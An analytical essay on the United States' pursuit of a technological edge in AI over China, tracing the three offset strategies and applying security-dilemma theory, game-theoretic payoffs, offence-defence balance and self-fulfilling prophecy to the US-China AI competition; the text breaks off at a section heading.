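# The US pursuit of a technological edge in AI and the security dilemma with near-peer competitors

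## American strategy and the technological edge

Since the early 1950s the United States has tried to make up for its rivals' larger armies with better technology. Defence planners call this lead in quality a technological edge. The United States now wants the same kind of lead in artificial intelligence (AI), above all over China. If it speeds up its AI programmes because it fears that China will catch up, China may speed up in response, and it is unclear which country would end up ahead.

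American officials tend to argue that the United States will keep its technological lead if it moves fast enough. Critics suspect that American advances will instead alarm China and Russia and spur them to catch up, costing the United States the lead it was trying to protect. The dispute is older than AI. The United States gained a technological lead twice during the Cold War and later saw it shrink, and Pentagon officials had those two episodes in mind when they first made AI a central part of American strategy.

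### The first two offsets

An offset strategy uses superior technology to make up for a rival's advantage in numbers or position. Historians now count three, although nobody in the 1950s spoke of a "First Offset". According to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021), a study sponsored by a Pentagon history office, advocates of the Third Offset added the numbers later, partly to win support for it.

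The First Offset was President Dwight Eisenhower's response to the Soviet army. He estimated that the West would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones, according to *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015), the transcript of a Washington forum. He thought raising them would cripple the American economy, and the European allies could not or would not fill the gap. So under his "New Look" policy of 1953, the United States kept the army in Europe small and threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, in which it then had a long lead.

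Hasik (2018) notes in *Beyond the Third Offset* that Eisenhower's planners expected from the start that the American nuclear lead would not last, because the Soviet Union would eventually have many nuclear weapons of its own. As the Soviet Union built these weapons and made them harder to destroy in a first strike, the American threat to start a nuclear war over a lesser attack became less believable.

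By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity and still had the bigger army. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, led the second attempt from 1977, building on a Pentagon study begun in 1973. Soviet doctrine was to attack in successive waves, with fresh tank formations held well behind the front to pour through any gap. Brown and Perry wanted to destroy those formations without nuclear weapons, using stealth aircraft, better sensors and guided munitions. In one project, Assault Breaker, sensors on aircraft located the armour and surface-to-surface missiles scattered small anti-tank munitions over it. The Pentagon demonstrated the system in New Mexico in 1982. Two years later Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, concluded that such weapons could be nearly as effective on the battlefield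 as nuclear ones.

Part of the Second Offset's appeal was the expense it would impose on the Soviet Union. Andrew Marshall, one of the strategists behind it, had argued in 1972 that the United States could raise Soviet costs by drawing the Soviet Union into matching American modernisation, a reaction he counted as a benefit.

In 1991 an American-led coalition used the new weapons to defeat Iraq, which then had the world's fourth-largest army, within six weeks. Perry called the result a revolutionary advance. But Iraq was far weaker than the Soviet Union, the opponent the weapons were built for. Since the Soviet invasion of Western Europe never came, Gentile and colleagues conclude that nobody can show that either offset would have worked in a war. The American belief in offsets rests on their record as a deterrent, and it is always hard to prove that deterrence worked.

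### Why parity looked dangerous

China and Russia studied the American campaigns of 1991 and 2003. While the United States was fighting insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq, they built their own long-range guided missiles, air defences, and the sensor networks needed to aim them. Some of the knowledge was stolen, and one American official complained to Gentile and colleagues that pulling ahead was "nearly impossible if the Chinese were in the car with us".

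*Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea, 2025) records an explanation from Bajraktari, who helped to run the Third Offset at the Pentagon, of why equality should frighten a country with the world's most expensive armed forces. The United States fights what he called "away games", far from its own territory. Before the 1991 war it spent months building up troops and supplies in Saudi Arabia, and Iraq did not attack them during that time. An opponent with accurate long-range missiles would attack the build-up itself, striking ports, airfields and aircraft carriers on the first day. China therefore needed to equal the United States only in the waters near its own coast, not around the world. Planners call this approach anti-access/area denial, meaning the use of weapons to keep an enemy out of a region or make it deadly to operate there.

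Bajraktari's other reasons concern what a rival might conclude. America's promises to defend its allies depend on its ability to get forces there in time. If a rival believes it can seize its objective before American forces respond, it may be tempted to try. Nuclear parity does not remove this temptation and may even strengthen it, because a quick conventional war can look safer when each side expects the other to avoid nuclear war. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox.

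These reasons come from the people who built the response, so they are better evidence of what the Pentagon feared than of the true balance of forces. Gentile and colleagues describe what defence planners perceived and expressly decline to judge how far China and Russia had actually caught up. They add that in 2014 many in Washington still found it "somewhat heretical" to treat either country as a strategic competitor.

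### The Third Offset and the near-peers

Robert Work, a former Marine artillery officer who became deputy secretary of defence in May 2014, did the most to change that. Chuck Hagel, the defence secretary, announced the new programme on November 15, 2014, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. The aim this time was to overcome Chinese and Russian missiles and battle networks. Hagel named no single technology, but Work favoured autonomy and AI. An advisory panel had told him that both were at an inflection point, though it admitted that it could not prove this.

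A year later, Work described the idea in some detail in the Department of War's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript. Learning machines would respond to cyberattacks and incoming missiles faster than any person could. Other software would sort data for commanders and pilots but leave the decisions to them. He considered the F-35, which he called a flying sensor computer, the best existing example. Soldiers would carry electronic aids, crewed and uncrewed vehicles would fight together, and autonomous weapons would join them on one network. He thought the previous advantage had lasted nearly forty years, but he expected this one to be shorter and said the United States would have to keep renewing it.

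The offices that Work set up had wound down by 2018. Gentile and colleagues credit the programme with changing how the Pentagon thought about great powers and Silicon Valley, but in 2020 they thought it was too early to say whether it had achieved an offset.

A near-peer competitor is a state close enough in power to contest the United States militarily. In his talk, Work used a demanding test for a great power, borrowed from the political scientist John Mearsheimer. The state must be able to take on the United States in a conventional war, and its nuclear forces must be able to survive a first strike. Work found that only China and Russia met the test, and Hasik calls the same two states "near-peer". Russia fits the label less well. The Obama administration regarded it as a declining power even after the annexation of Crimea, and the American debate about AI is overwhelmingly about China.

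### What changes when the technology is AI

Three terms recur in that debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and computing time that developers need to train and run such models. AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that helps a retailer plan deliveries can also help an army plan its supplies.

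Dual-use technology makes it harder for the government to preserve its technological advantage. Matt Turpin, a former Pentagon official, gave Gentile and colleagues the example of Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear from the 1980s. He said the United States had blocked its export to the Soviet Union because engineers there might learn from its electronics. By the mid-2010s such a ban would have been pointless, since Chinese firms would have been supplying the parts. Military laboratories had produced most of the important advances in the first two offset strategies. By 2014 private companies were producing them, often for customers worldwide, which is why Hasik doubted that AI would give the United States a lasting advantage.

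The Pentagon now buys from those companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI firms to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). So when officials speak of the American lead in AI, it is often hard to tell whether they mean commercial models, military systems, or both.

### From an edge to dominance

The statements of aim run as follows.

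- November 2014: Hagel calls for investment in innovation so that the military's "technological edge", among other strengths, keeps it ahead of any potential adversary, in a speech reported by AIP, the American Institute of Physics.
- 2018: A new National Defense Strategy takes over many of Work's ideas. Its subtitle is "Sharpening the American Military's Competitive Edge".
- February 2019: President Donald Trump signs an order on "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", the earliest of the orders on the government's web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*.
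- 2022: The Special Competitive Studies Project, a private group under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, proposes an "Offset-X" to restore American military-technological superiority.
- July 2025: In a foreword to the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The means include faster innovation, new data centres and tighter enforcement of limits on chip exports.
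- June 2026: In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and orders agencies to give national security staff the most advanced frontier models without delay.
- September 2026: Asked whether the industry should slow down, Trump replies that he wants to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", as the news report *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) records. Later that month Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announces plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts as the military's twelfth combatant command.

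American defense officials spoke of "dominance" before the word appeared in AI policy. In January 2015 Work credited Hagel with a plan to advance America's "military dominance", and he ended the same speech by hoping for a continuing "over-match". A sharp contrast between a modest Obama-era edge and a grandiose Trump-era supremacy therefore oversimplifies the record.

Two things changed. Hagel and Work meant military superiority, whereas the 2025 foreword extends the claim to technology in general. Work also expected a temporary advantage, while the 2026 memorandum calls for an enduring one. The second change seems more important. An offset has succeeded, at least on paper, once the rival's advantage no longer tempts it to attack, but the pursuit of unchallenged dominance has no such stopping point, because any serious Chinese progress counts as a challenge. Schmidt's group, whose advisers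 include Work, still prefers the older aim. *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025), published two months after the Action Plan, recommended a new offset partly because it would not require the pursuit of "presently unrealistic supremacy".

Slogans are a poor guide to what a government does. The same memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and controllable. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the memorandum and an executive order from the same month as a turn towards caution. But the public statements are the easiest signals for foreign governments to read.

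### The self-defeat argument

The case that this pursuit defeats itself has four steps.

1. The United States seeks a technological lead in order to be safe.
2. Its rivals feel threatened by the lead, or by the attempt to gain one, and respond with efforts of their own.
3. Their response, together with the ordinary spread of technology, narrows the lead.
4. Washington takes the narrowing as proof that its fears were justified, and pushes harder.

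The fourth step leads back to the first, and each round leaves both sides more heavily committed.

American officials themselves supply the evidence for step 1, and there are also signs of step 4. The news report *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who was defending a large AI research programme when he told Congress in July 2026 that American technological dominance "cannot be taken for granted". *US military supremacy* (Kim, 2026) reports that alarm at China's rise brought urgent calls for bigger defence budgets in December 2026, at the forum where Hagel had launched the Third Offset. Neither example shows that the alarm is mistaken, because a government that really was losing its lead would talk in the same way.

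Step 2 is harder to establish because it is a causal claim. China might want advanced AI for its economy or its own ambitions, regardless of what the United States did. Chinese reactions to the Third Offset are an obvious place to look for evidence of whether China was responding to American strategy.

Step 3 conflates the ordinary spread of technology, which happens even when nobody feels threatened, with rivals' reactions to a perceived threat. If ordinary spread alone explains why the American lead is narrowing, the lead is temporary but can still be well worth having. The First Offset provided about two decades of deterrence at a price Eisenhower thought the country could afford. The pursuit of an edge is self-defeating only if it makes the lead shrink faster than it otherwise would have, or leaves the United States less safe than a slower effort would.

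Work was aware of the concern that rivals would imitate the United States, but it did not trouble him. In 2015 he said that everybody stresses the "fast" in "fast followers", but he thought about the "followers", because rivals who were chasing the United States were still behind it. He even hoped that copying American methods would force an authoritarian rival to loosen control over its armed forces and eventually its society, which would make war less likely.

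That confidence depends on the follower starting from further back, and a new technology can cancel the head start. Hasik's example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. It made every other battleship obsolescent, including Britain's own large fleet, and so gave Germany some hope of catching up. Germany never did outbuild Britain, so the example doesn't fully support either side. With AI, Hasik worries about American expeditions, which still depend on huge supply dumps, a few ports and some very large ships. These would be excellent targets if cheap autonomous weapons became available to everyone, and China could end up offsetting the United States.

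## What a security dilemma is, and whether AI creates one

The argument that an American lead in AI could be self-defeating applies an old idea from international relations, the security dilemma. A state that fears attack builds up its forces. Its neighbours cannot be sure why, so they build up theirs, and all of them may end up poorer and less safe even though none wanted a war. Whether this describes the United States and China depends on what the two governments want and on what kind of technology AI is.

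### The original idea

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to anarchy, meaning the absence of a higher authority that can protect one group or state from another. Each must therefore worry that others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Herz called the result a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". He thought human societies had always faced this dilemma and that the atomic stand-off of his day was only the extreme case.

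The standard statement of the security dilemma comes from Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, which argues that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Individuals can usually protect themselves without threatening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on their windows. But before 1914 Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that big could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought this was partly right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked the threat their own navy already posed to German trade and colonies.

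Governments find it hard to believe that they frighten anyone. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. A government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious will take any protest as a sign of guilt. Jervis considered this one of the main ways the dilemma gets worse.

### The logic in numbers

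Suppose two states must each decide whether to race for a new military technology or hold back, without first seeing the other's choice. The table shows one state's payoff for each outcome. The other state's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 3 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but their order matches that of the Stag Hunt, a game Jervis took from Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag, which they all want most. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts the rest has a reason to go after the rabbit first.

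Let *p* be the chance that the other state restrains. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing has one of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint has the higher expected payoff only if *p* is greater than two thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both hold back. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got from mutual restraint.

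A less frightening worst case makes restraint easier. If being the only side to show restraint is worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. Jervis thought fear of exploitation was the strongest driver of the dilemma, and that states able to survive a broken agreement or a surprise attack could wait and see. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time. Supporters said catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets got there first. Much of the disagreement about AI is likewise about how bad it would be to come second. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that coming second is worth 0.

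Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because a state that gets ahead can use its lead to take what it wants. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance does not help, since a state that was certain of the other's restraint would race anyway. Jervis adds that this holds only if the two sides play once. If they expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely, cooperation can make sense again. The result also depends on the payoff for racing together, which people who think a race to superintelligence could end in disaster for both sides would put far below 2.

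Policymakers can also easily overlook the best outcome. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. An argument that compares only an American lead in AI with a Chinese one likewise leaves out the possibility that neither country pursues a lead.

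### Insecure states and greedy ones

Whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5 to a state depends largely on what it wants. A security seeker would not expand if it felt safe. A revisionist state wants to change the existing order for its own gain even when it is safe. A security dilemma in the strict sense requires security seekers on both sides. If either state is revisionist, their aims conflict, and understanding each other better would only make that clearer.

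The distinction between "greedy" and insecure states matters because the remedies differ. In the Foreign Affairs essay *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it by strengthening one's military advantages and showing resolve. An insecure state is harder to deal with, since the same measures may frighten it into arming further. Charles Glaser has argued since 1995 that cooperation, or even one-sided restraint, can be the best policy for a state that wants to be safe. One of his examples is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up almost all defences against nuclear missiles. Although a missile shield is defensive, a country with a good one could strike first and survive the reply, so each side was safer if the other had none.

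Telling which kind of state one faces is difficult even in hindsight. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) writes that if it was, historians should find that both governments thought mainly about defending themselves, regretted the hostility and looked for ways to reduce it. They should also find that the chief obstacle to a settlement was the fear that the other side would take advantage. A government may take the same hostile action out of hope or out of fear, so behaviour rarely reveals the motive, and Jervis wanted historians to go to the archives.

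His account of the Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it can be to tell defensive aims from offensive ones. At first glance, Nikita Khrushchev seems to have sent missiles to Cuba to defend the island and the Soviet Union. Later research suggested that he also had an offensive aim, which was to strengthen his position for pressing the United States over West Berlin. But he probably pressed over Berlin to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and prop up East Germany, which were largely defensive aims. Scholars of the AI competition don't have the secret files needed for this kind of work, so any judgment about Chinese or American motives has to be provisional.

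### Doubts about motives

Mearsheimer, whose test for a great power Work borrowed, is an offensive realist. Offensive realists think the distinction between security seekers and revisionists matters much less than Glaser believes. They argue that a state can never be sure what others will want in twenty years and is safest when it is stronger than all of them, so even a state that cares only about survival will try to dominate. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, surveys the past 226 years and describes great-power competition as endemic. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, concludes that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

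In an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) replies to offensive realism that the pursuit of power can backfire if other states join forces against the strongest one. If a rival has given a credible sign of restraint, it may be irrational to ignore it. Kot also calls offensive realism fatalistic, but that is an objection to the theory's consequences and doesn't show that it is wrong. The 1972 treaty is better evidence against the theory because two bitter rivals agreed to leave themselves exposed, though it covered only one kind of weapon and they kept competing in other areas.

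If Mearsheimer and Rosato are right about offensive realism, China will compete with the United States whatever Washington says about its intentions, and the American lead will be harder to sustain. They disagree with Glaser about whether American restraint would have made any difference.

Another objection is that China is a revisionist state. In *Scared Strait*, Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024) criticise Jessica Chen Weiss and two co-authors for claiming that China, Taiwan and the United States are in a security dilemma. They argue that such a dilemma requires a defensive-minded state, a description that fits poorly with a government preparing to take Taiwan by force. If they are right, American restraint would give China an opening. Jervis recognised this danger. He thought British leaders in the 1930s had learned the lesson of the First World War too well, and treated Hitler as an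 insecure man with limited grievances.

But a state can be revisionist about one thing and frightened about another. As Jervis observes, few states are completely satisfied, and aggressors stand out by the sacrifices and risks they will accept to change things. China might intend to take Taiwan and also fear that American AI will one day threaten its government, its economy or its nuclear forces. Similarly, *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, an essay from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, questions whether either country's intentions are purely defensive and suggests that the United States may be a revisionist power too, but still warns that feedback between the two countries could lead to war. This position seems right, though it weakens the case for reassurance, which works only on the part of a rival's behaviour that comes from fear.

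The suspicion about the United States has some basis in its own documents. The 2025 Action Plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, and a Chinese reader could reasonably ask how that differs from greed. The usual American reply is that the United States cannot protect its allies across two oceans without a lead. Jervis described the same difficulty in 1978. If the United States could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation on behalf of Western Europe, it was also to some extent a menace to the Soviet Union, whether or not it wanted to be.

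This reply defends American motives, but it implies a security dilemma that may be impossible to resolve. In his later essay, Jervis imagines two states that would both be willing to give up expansion, but each feels secure only when its army is larger than the other's. He calls this a "deep" security dilemma. Neither side is missing an opportunity to resolve it, because no gesture by either can give both what they need. If the United States can feel safe only while it leads in AI, and China only when it no longer trails, both may want only security and still be unable to feel safe at the same time.

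### Jervis's four worlds

In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that the severity of a security dilemma depends on two features of the weapons and geography involved. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. The second is distinguishability, which is how well outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Jervis described four possible worlds, depending on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell them apart.

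| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and arms races are likely | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often be secure together |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that most of history had resembled the top right-hand corner. Fortifications are hard to attack, but the armies that hold them can usually march out and attack too. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left. The short German victories of the 1860s and 1870s had persuaded governments that the attacker wins, so each of them planned to move first. They were wrong, because the trenches and machine guns of the First World War favored the defender. If governments had understood the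 technology they already owned, they would have been in the safest of the four worlds. Instead, their mistaken belief created the same dangers as if attack really had been easier.

The offence-defence balance affects arms races by changing how much each side spends in response to the other. If defence is cheap, a state can counter a dollar of new enemy weapons with less than a dollar of its own. If each side responds to every new dollar with fifty cents, one extra dollar leads to two dollars of spending in total, and the reactions die out. If each side responds with more than a dollar, the reactions keep growing.

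Jervis's best example of distinguishability is nuclear weapons. Land-based missiles can destroy cities in retaliation, but they can also destroy the enemy's missiles in a surprise attack, so one side's extra missiles threaten the other's. Missile submarines are poor weapons for hunting each other, so two countries that rely on them can each build as many as they like without making the other's less safe.

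### Does AI favour the attacker?

AI does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it is used in many weapons and in much else. Meserole (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* that it would worsen the dilemma simply by making rivals harder to predict. In the 1930s the great powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but not how an enemy would combine them, until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each feared that the other's missiles might be more powerful than its own. Meserole thought AI combined both kinds of uncertainty. He wrote before the current generation of models, and some of his worries, such as quantum computing, are less relevant to the present competition. But his general point has held up fairly well, because a planner who doesn't know what a rival's AI will be able to do in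 three years has a reason to assume the worst.

Uncertainty makes governments nervous whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics*, a Temple University study by Brown, bases its account of the balance between the two on 2018 work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They expected progress in AI to increase the number of weapons that armies can deploy and the number of software flaws that hackers can find. Both increases would help attackers at first but, beyond some point, would help defenders.

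A simple calculation shows how that reversal could happen with software. In a hypothetical program with 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender search separately, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If each finds 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker finds ten, of which the defender will on average have repaired one, so nine remain usable. If each finds half, 25 remain usable, and if each finds 90 percent, nine do. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker until each can find half the flaws, and help the defender after that. In practice defenders probably need to find more than half before they benefit, because repairs take time and a single open flaw may be enough to get in.

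The same arithmetic shows why one country's lead might frighten another. Suppose the leading country can find half of all flaws and its rival only a tenth. The leader can then exploit 45 flaws in its rival's software, while the rival can exploit only five in the leader's. If both could find only a tenth, each would face nine. The leader's progress has therefore made it safer and its rival much more exposed, even if the leader bought the tools only to repair its own systems. Jervis described this relationship in 1978, although he defined the balance between offense and defense in terms of armies and territory.

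Physical combat is harder to generalise about. Brown counted autonomous weapons and drone swarms as offensive and saw no good defence against them, though they might deter war if both sides had them. But a swarm that can sink an invasion fleet is a defensive weapon for the side being invaded. Hasik's fear about American ports and supply ships, described earlier, amounts to a fear that cheap autonomous weapons will favour the side that does not have to travel. Around Taiwan, such weapons might help the island to stop a landing, or they might help China to hold off an American force sent to reverse one. Jervis pointed out that when an invader can set up defences quickly, strong defence helps it to keep what it has seized.

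So nobody can yet say with confidence which column of the table AI belongs in, and the answer may well differ between cyberspace and the sea. The experience of 1914 suggests that this may not matter much in the short run, because leaders who believe that the first country to build powerful AI will have a decisive advantage have the same reason to hurry whether or not they are right.

### Telling civilian AI from military AI

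Jervis asked whether outsiders could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. With AI, outsiders often cannot tell whether a project is military at all. Kot's thesis is about dual-use distinguishability, meaning how easily one state can tell another's civilian uses of a technology from its military uses. When distinguishability is low, a revisionist state can pass off a weapons project as a commercial one, and a peaceful state cannot prove that its commercial project is purely commercial. A frightened rival may then treat the other state's whole technology sector as part of its armed forces.

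Earlier writers mostly looked for the cause in the technology. Kot discusses a framework by Alan Hickey, a geopolitics analyst at OpenAI, which considers what goes into a model, how capable it is, what its users ask of it, and how far civilian and military deployments overlap. General-purpose models are hard to classify by these criteria because the chips and data that go into them suit almost any purpose, and a very capable model can easily be switched from one task to another.

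Kot accepts this but thinks that how a country organises its economy also matters. The United States worries less about Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chips than about China's recent progress in technology, so technology alone cannot explain the fear.

One part of the theory is the relationship between the state and business. Where shareholders and competitive markets direct companies, a government has less power to turn a firm's technology to its own ends. Where the state owns firms, supplies them with cheap credit, or holds special shares with veto rights, outsiders will suspect that any company may have to help the army if the government asks. The other part is civil-military integration, or how far civilian and military industry share technology, factories and staff. Signs of it include a national strategy for combining them, armed forces that adopt commercial inventions, and former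 weapons makers that now sell to civilians. The two parts can vary separately, since a state-owned firm may make only consumer goods and a private contractor may make only missiles.

The Taiwan comparison is less conclusive than it looks because the United States also regards Taiwan as a friend, and governments have many reasons not to worry about their friends' technology. A better test would be a friendly country where business and the military are hard to separate. Kot applies the theory only to the tightening of American export controls on China, and warns that one case cannot show that the theory holds more generally.

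Still, the theory is useful, partly because it also applies to the United States. Kot cites research which found that public and private institutions mix more deeply in American defence innovation than in Chinese, and that China has seen the American defence industry as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s. American AI companies that once turned down military work now increasingly take it, and the Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 bring eight firms onto its classified networks. A Chinese analyst who applied Kot's criteria to those firms would have good reason to count them as part of American military power, and may find their independence from the state less reassuring than Americans do.

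Even a perfect way of identifying military AI would not solve the problem, because a rival would still have to judge whether the system was for attack or defence. The two terms are also unclear outside war. Kot asks how to classify an American ban on selling advanced chips to China. The ban is defensive in that it keeps an American asset from a rival army, but it also holds back the rival's technology industry. Both descriptions are accurate, and each government will choose the one that suits it. For now, AI belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table, where peaceful intentions are hard to prove.

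### A test that found no dilemma

Brown studied whether the competition between the US and China over AI was a security dilemma. The study's evidence consists of speeches, government policies and think-tank reports, and ends in 2019. To count as a security dilemma, the competition had to meet all four conditions that Brown took from the scholar Shiping Tang.

- **Both states seek security.** Brown judged that they did. The evidence included Trump's remark in June 2019 that the two countries would be "strategic partners", and a 2015 agreement against commercial cyber-espionage.
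- **Both build up capabilities because they are unsure of each other.** Brown found this in China's national AI plan of 2017 and in the Pentagon's AI strategy of 2019.
- **Each reacts to the other in a recognisable chain of moves.** Brown found the start of a chain, with Chinese plans following American ones from 2014 to 2017. Then it stopped, because the Trump administration did very little about AI policy until February 2019.
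- **The offence-defence balance makes a spiral likely.** Following Garfinkel and Dafoe, Brown expected attackers to have the advantage in the near term.

The chain of reactions had broken, so Brown concluded that there was no security dilemma yet, but that one might well emerge. The negative result is somewhat more credible because Brown had expected to find a dilemma.

The study has weaknesses even for its own period. Leaders seldom announce aggressive plans in speeches, so public statements are poor evidence that a state only wants to be safe. A chain of reactions is also a doubtful condition for a security dilemma. In Jervis's account, the dilemma exists as soon as one state's precautions make another less safe, and the reactions come afterwards. A government may be slow to react because it has not been paying attention, which seems to be roughly what Brown found in Washington.

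The finding that Washington barely responded is now out of date. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Action Plan and the 2026 memorandum that followed both treat the competition as a matter of national security. A repeat of the study would probably find the chain of reactions that was missing in 2019.

But Brown's test, applied today, might no longer show that both states seek security. Where there was once talk of strategic partners, the United States now talks of unchallenged dominance, and China's preparations over Taiwan make it harder to accept that China seeks only security. If either country is seeking more than security, the competition is still not a security dilemma by Brown's criteria, but for a more worrying reason than the one Brown gave.

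## When the fear of losing a lead brings the loss about

If China draws level with the United States in AI, American officials will say they were right to worry, and their critics will say American pressure drove China to catch up. Observers won't be able to tell from the event alone who is right, because that depends on what China would have done if the United States had been calmer.

### Merton's bank

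*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Merton (1948), is the classic account of how a fear can make itself come true. Its example is a sound American bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank cannot pay its depositors, and they queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. Once the bank has closed, whoever started the rumour can claim to have been right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error".

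He also applied the idea to war. Two nations convinced that they will fight arm against each other, much as Herz described, and their expectation of war helps to cause one. A self-fulfilling fear likewise leads people to act in ways that bring about what they feared. In the AI debate, the feared event is the loss of the American lead.

Losing a technological lead differs from a bank run in two ways. First, nearly every technology spreads in time, so the fear that China will catch up may well be true from the start, though the belief about when it will do so can be false. Suppose China would need ten years to catch up, but American officials think it needs three and begin a crash programme. If China responds with a crash programme of its own and catches up in three years, the mistaken forecast has come true. Second, depositors ruin their bank themselves, whereas the United States can lose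 its lead only if a rival acts. The fear therefore brings about the loss only if China reacts strongly enough to outweigh whatever the American programme achieved.

The fear may even start with a bluff. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) repeats a warning from the AI expert Missy Cummings that countries can fake advances in AI fairly easily. Other countries may then spend heavily trying to match capabilities that don't exist.

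### What would have happened otherwise

When a country pushes harder because it fears losing its lead, the push may cause the loss, make little difference to a loss that was coming anyway, or prevent the loss. The table lists the evidence that would favour each possibility.

| | Without the push | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| **The fear causes the loss** | The lead would have lasted longer | The rival's effort rises soon after the leader's moves, and its internal papers give those moves as the reason |
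| **The loss was coming anyway** | The lead would have shrunk at about the same rate | The rival's effort began earlier, and countries with no reason to fear the leader are making similar efforts |
| **The fear prevents the loss** | The lead would have shrunk faster | The lead lasts longest where the leader pushed hardest, though the rival tried just as hard elsewhere |

Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a fear that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. Officials who give such a warning get little credit, because if the lead survives, sceptics can say that it was never in danger.

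Merton also thought that history could test claims of this kind. White trade unionists in the United States justified excluding Black workers from their unions by calling them strikebreakers. Merton replied that exclusion had left many of them no other way to get work, and pointed out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted Black workers. The equivalent test for AI would be for the United States to ease its pressure and see whether China's effort slackens, but governments rarely run such tests deliberately.

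The other kinds of evidence are easier to find but also easier to misread. Timing can mislead, because both countries may be reacting to the same breakthrough. Kot notes that some analysts date China's rush into frontier models to November 2022, when Chinese technology firms hurried to build their own versions of the newly released ChatGPT. An American advance did spur them, but their motive may have been commercial rather than fear of the US military. Comparison with other countries also suggests that governments pursue AI for reasons besides fear. Kot cites an OECD count of more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives in 69 countries, most of which have no reason to fear an American attack. Some of China's effort would surely have happened whatever the United States did.

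The scientists who urged the United States to build the atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. But Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the main beneficiary of the American project, after the United States itself, was the Soviet Union. Soviet spies stole the project's secrets, which helped their country build its own bomb sooner. Fear of Germany thus shortened the US lead over the Soviet Union, though without the project the United States would have had no nuclear lead to lose. The article accepts that the scientists were right to press ahead given what they knew in 1942.

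### Arms race or technology race?

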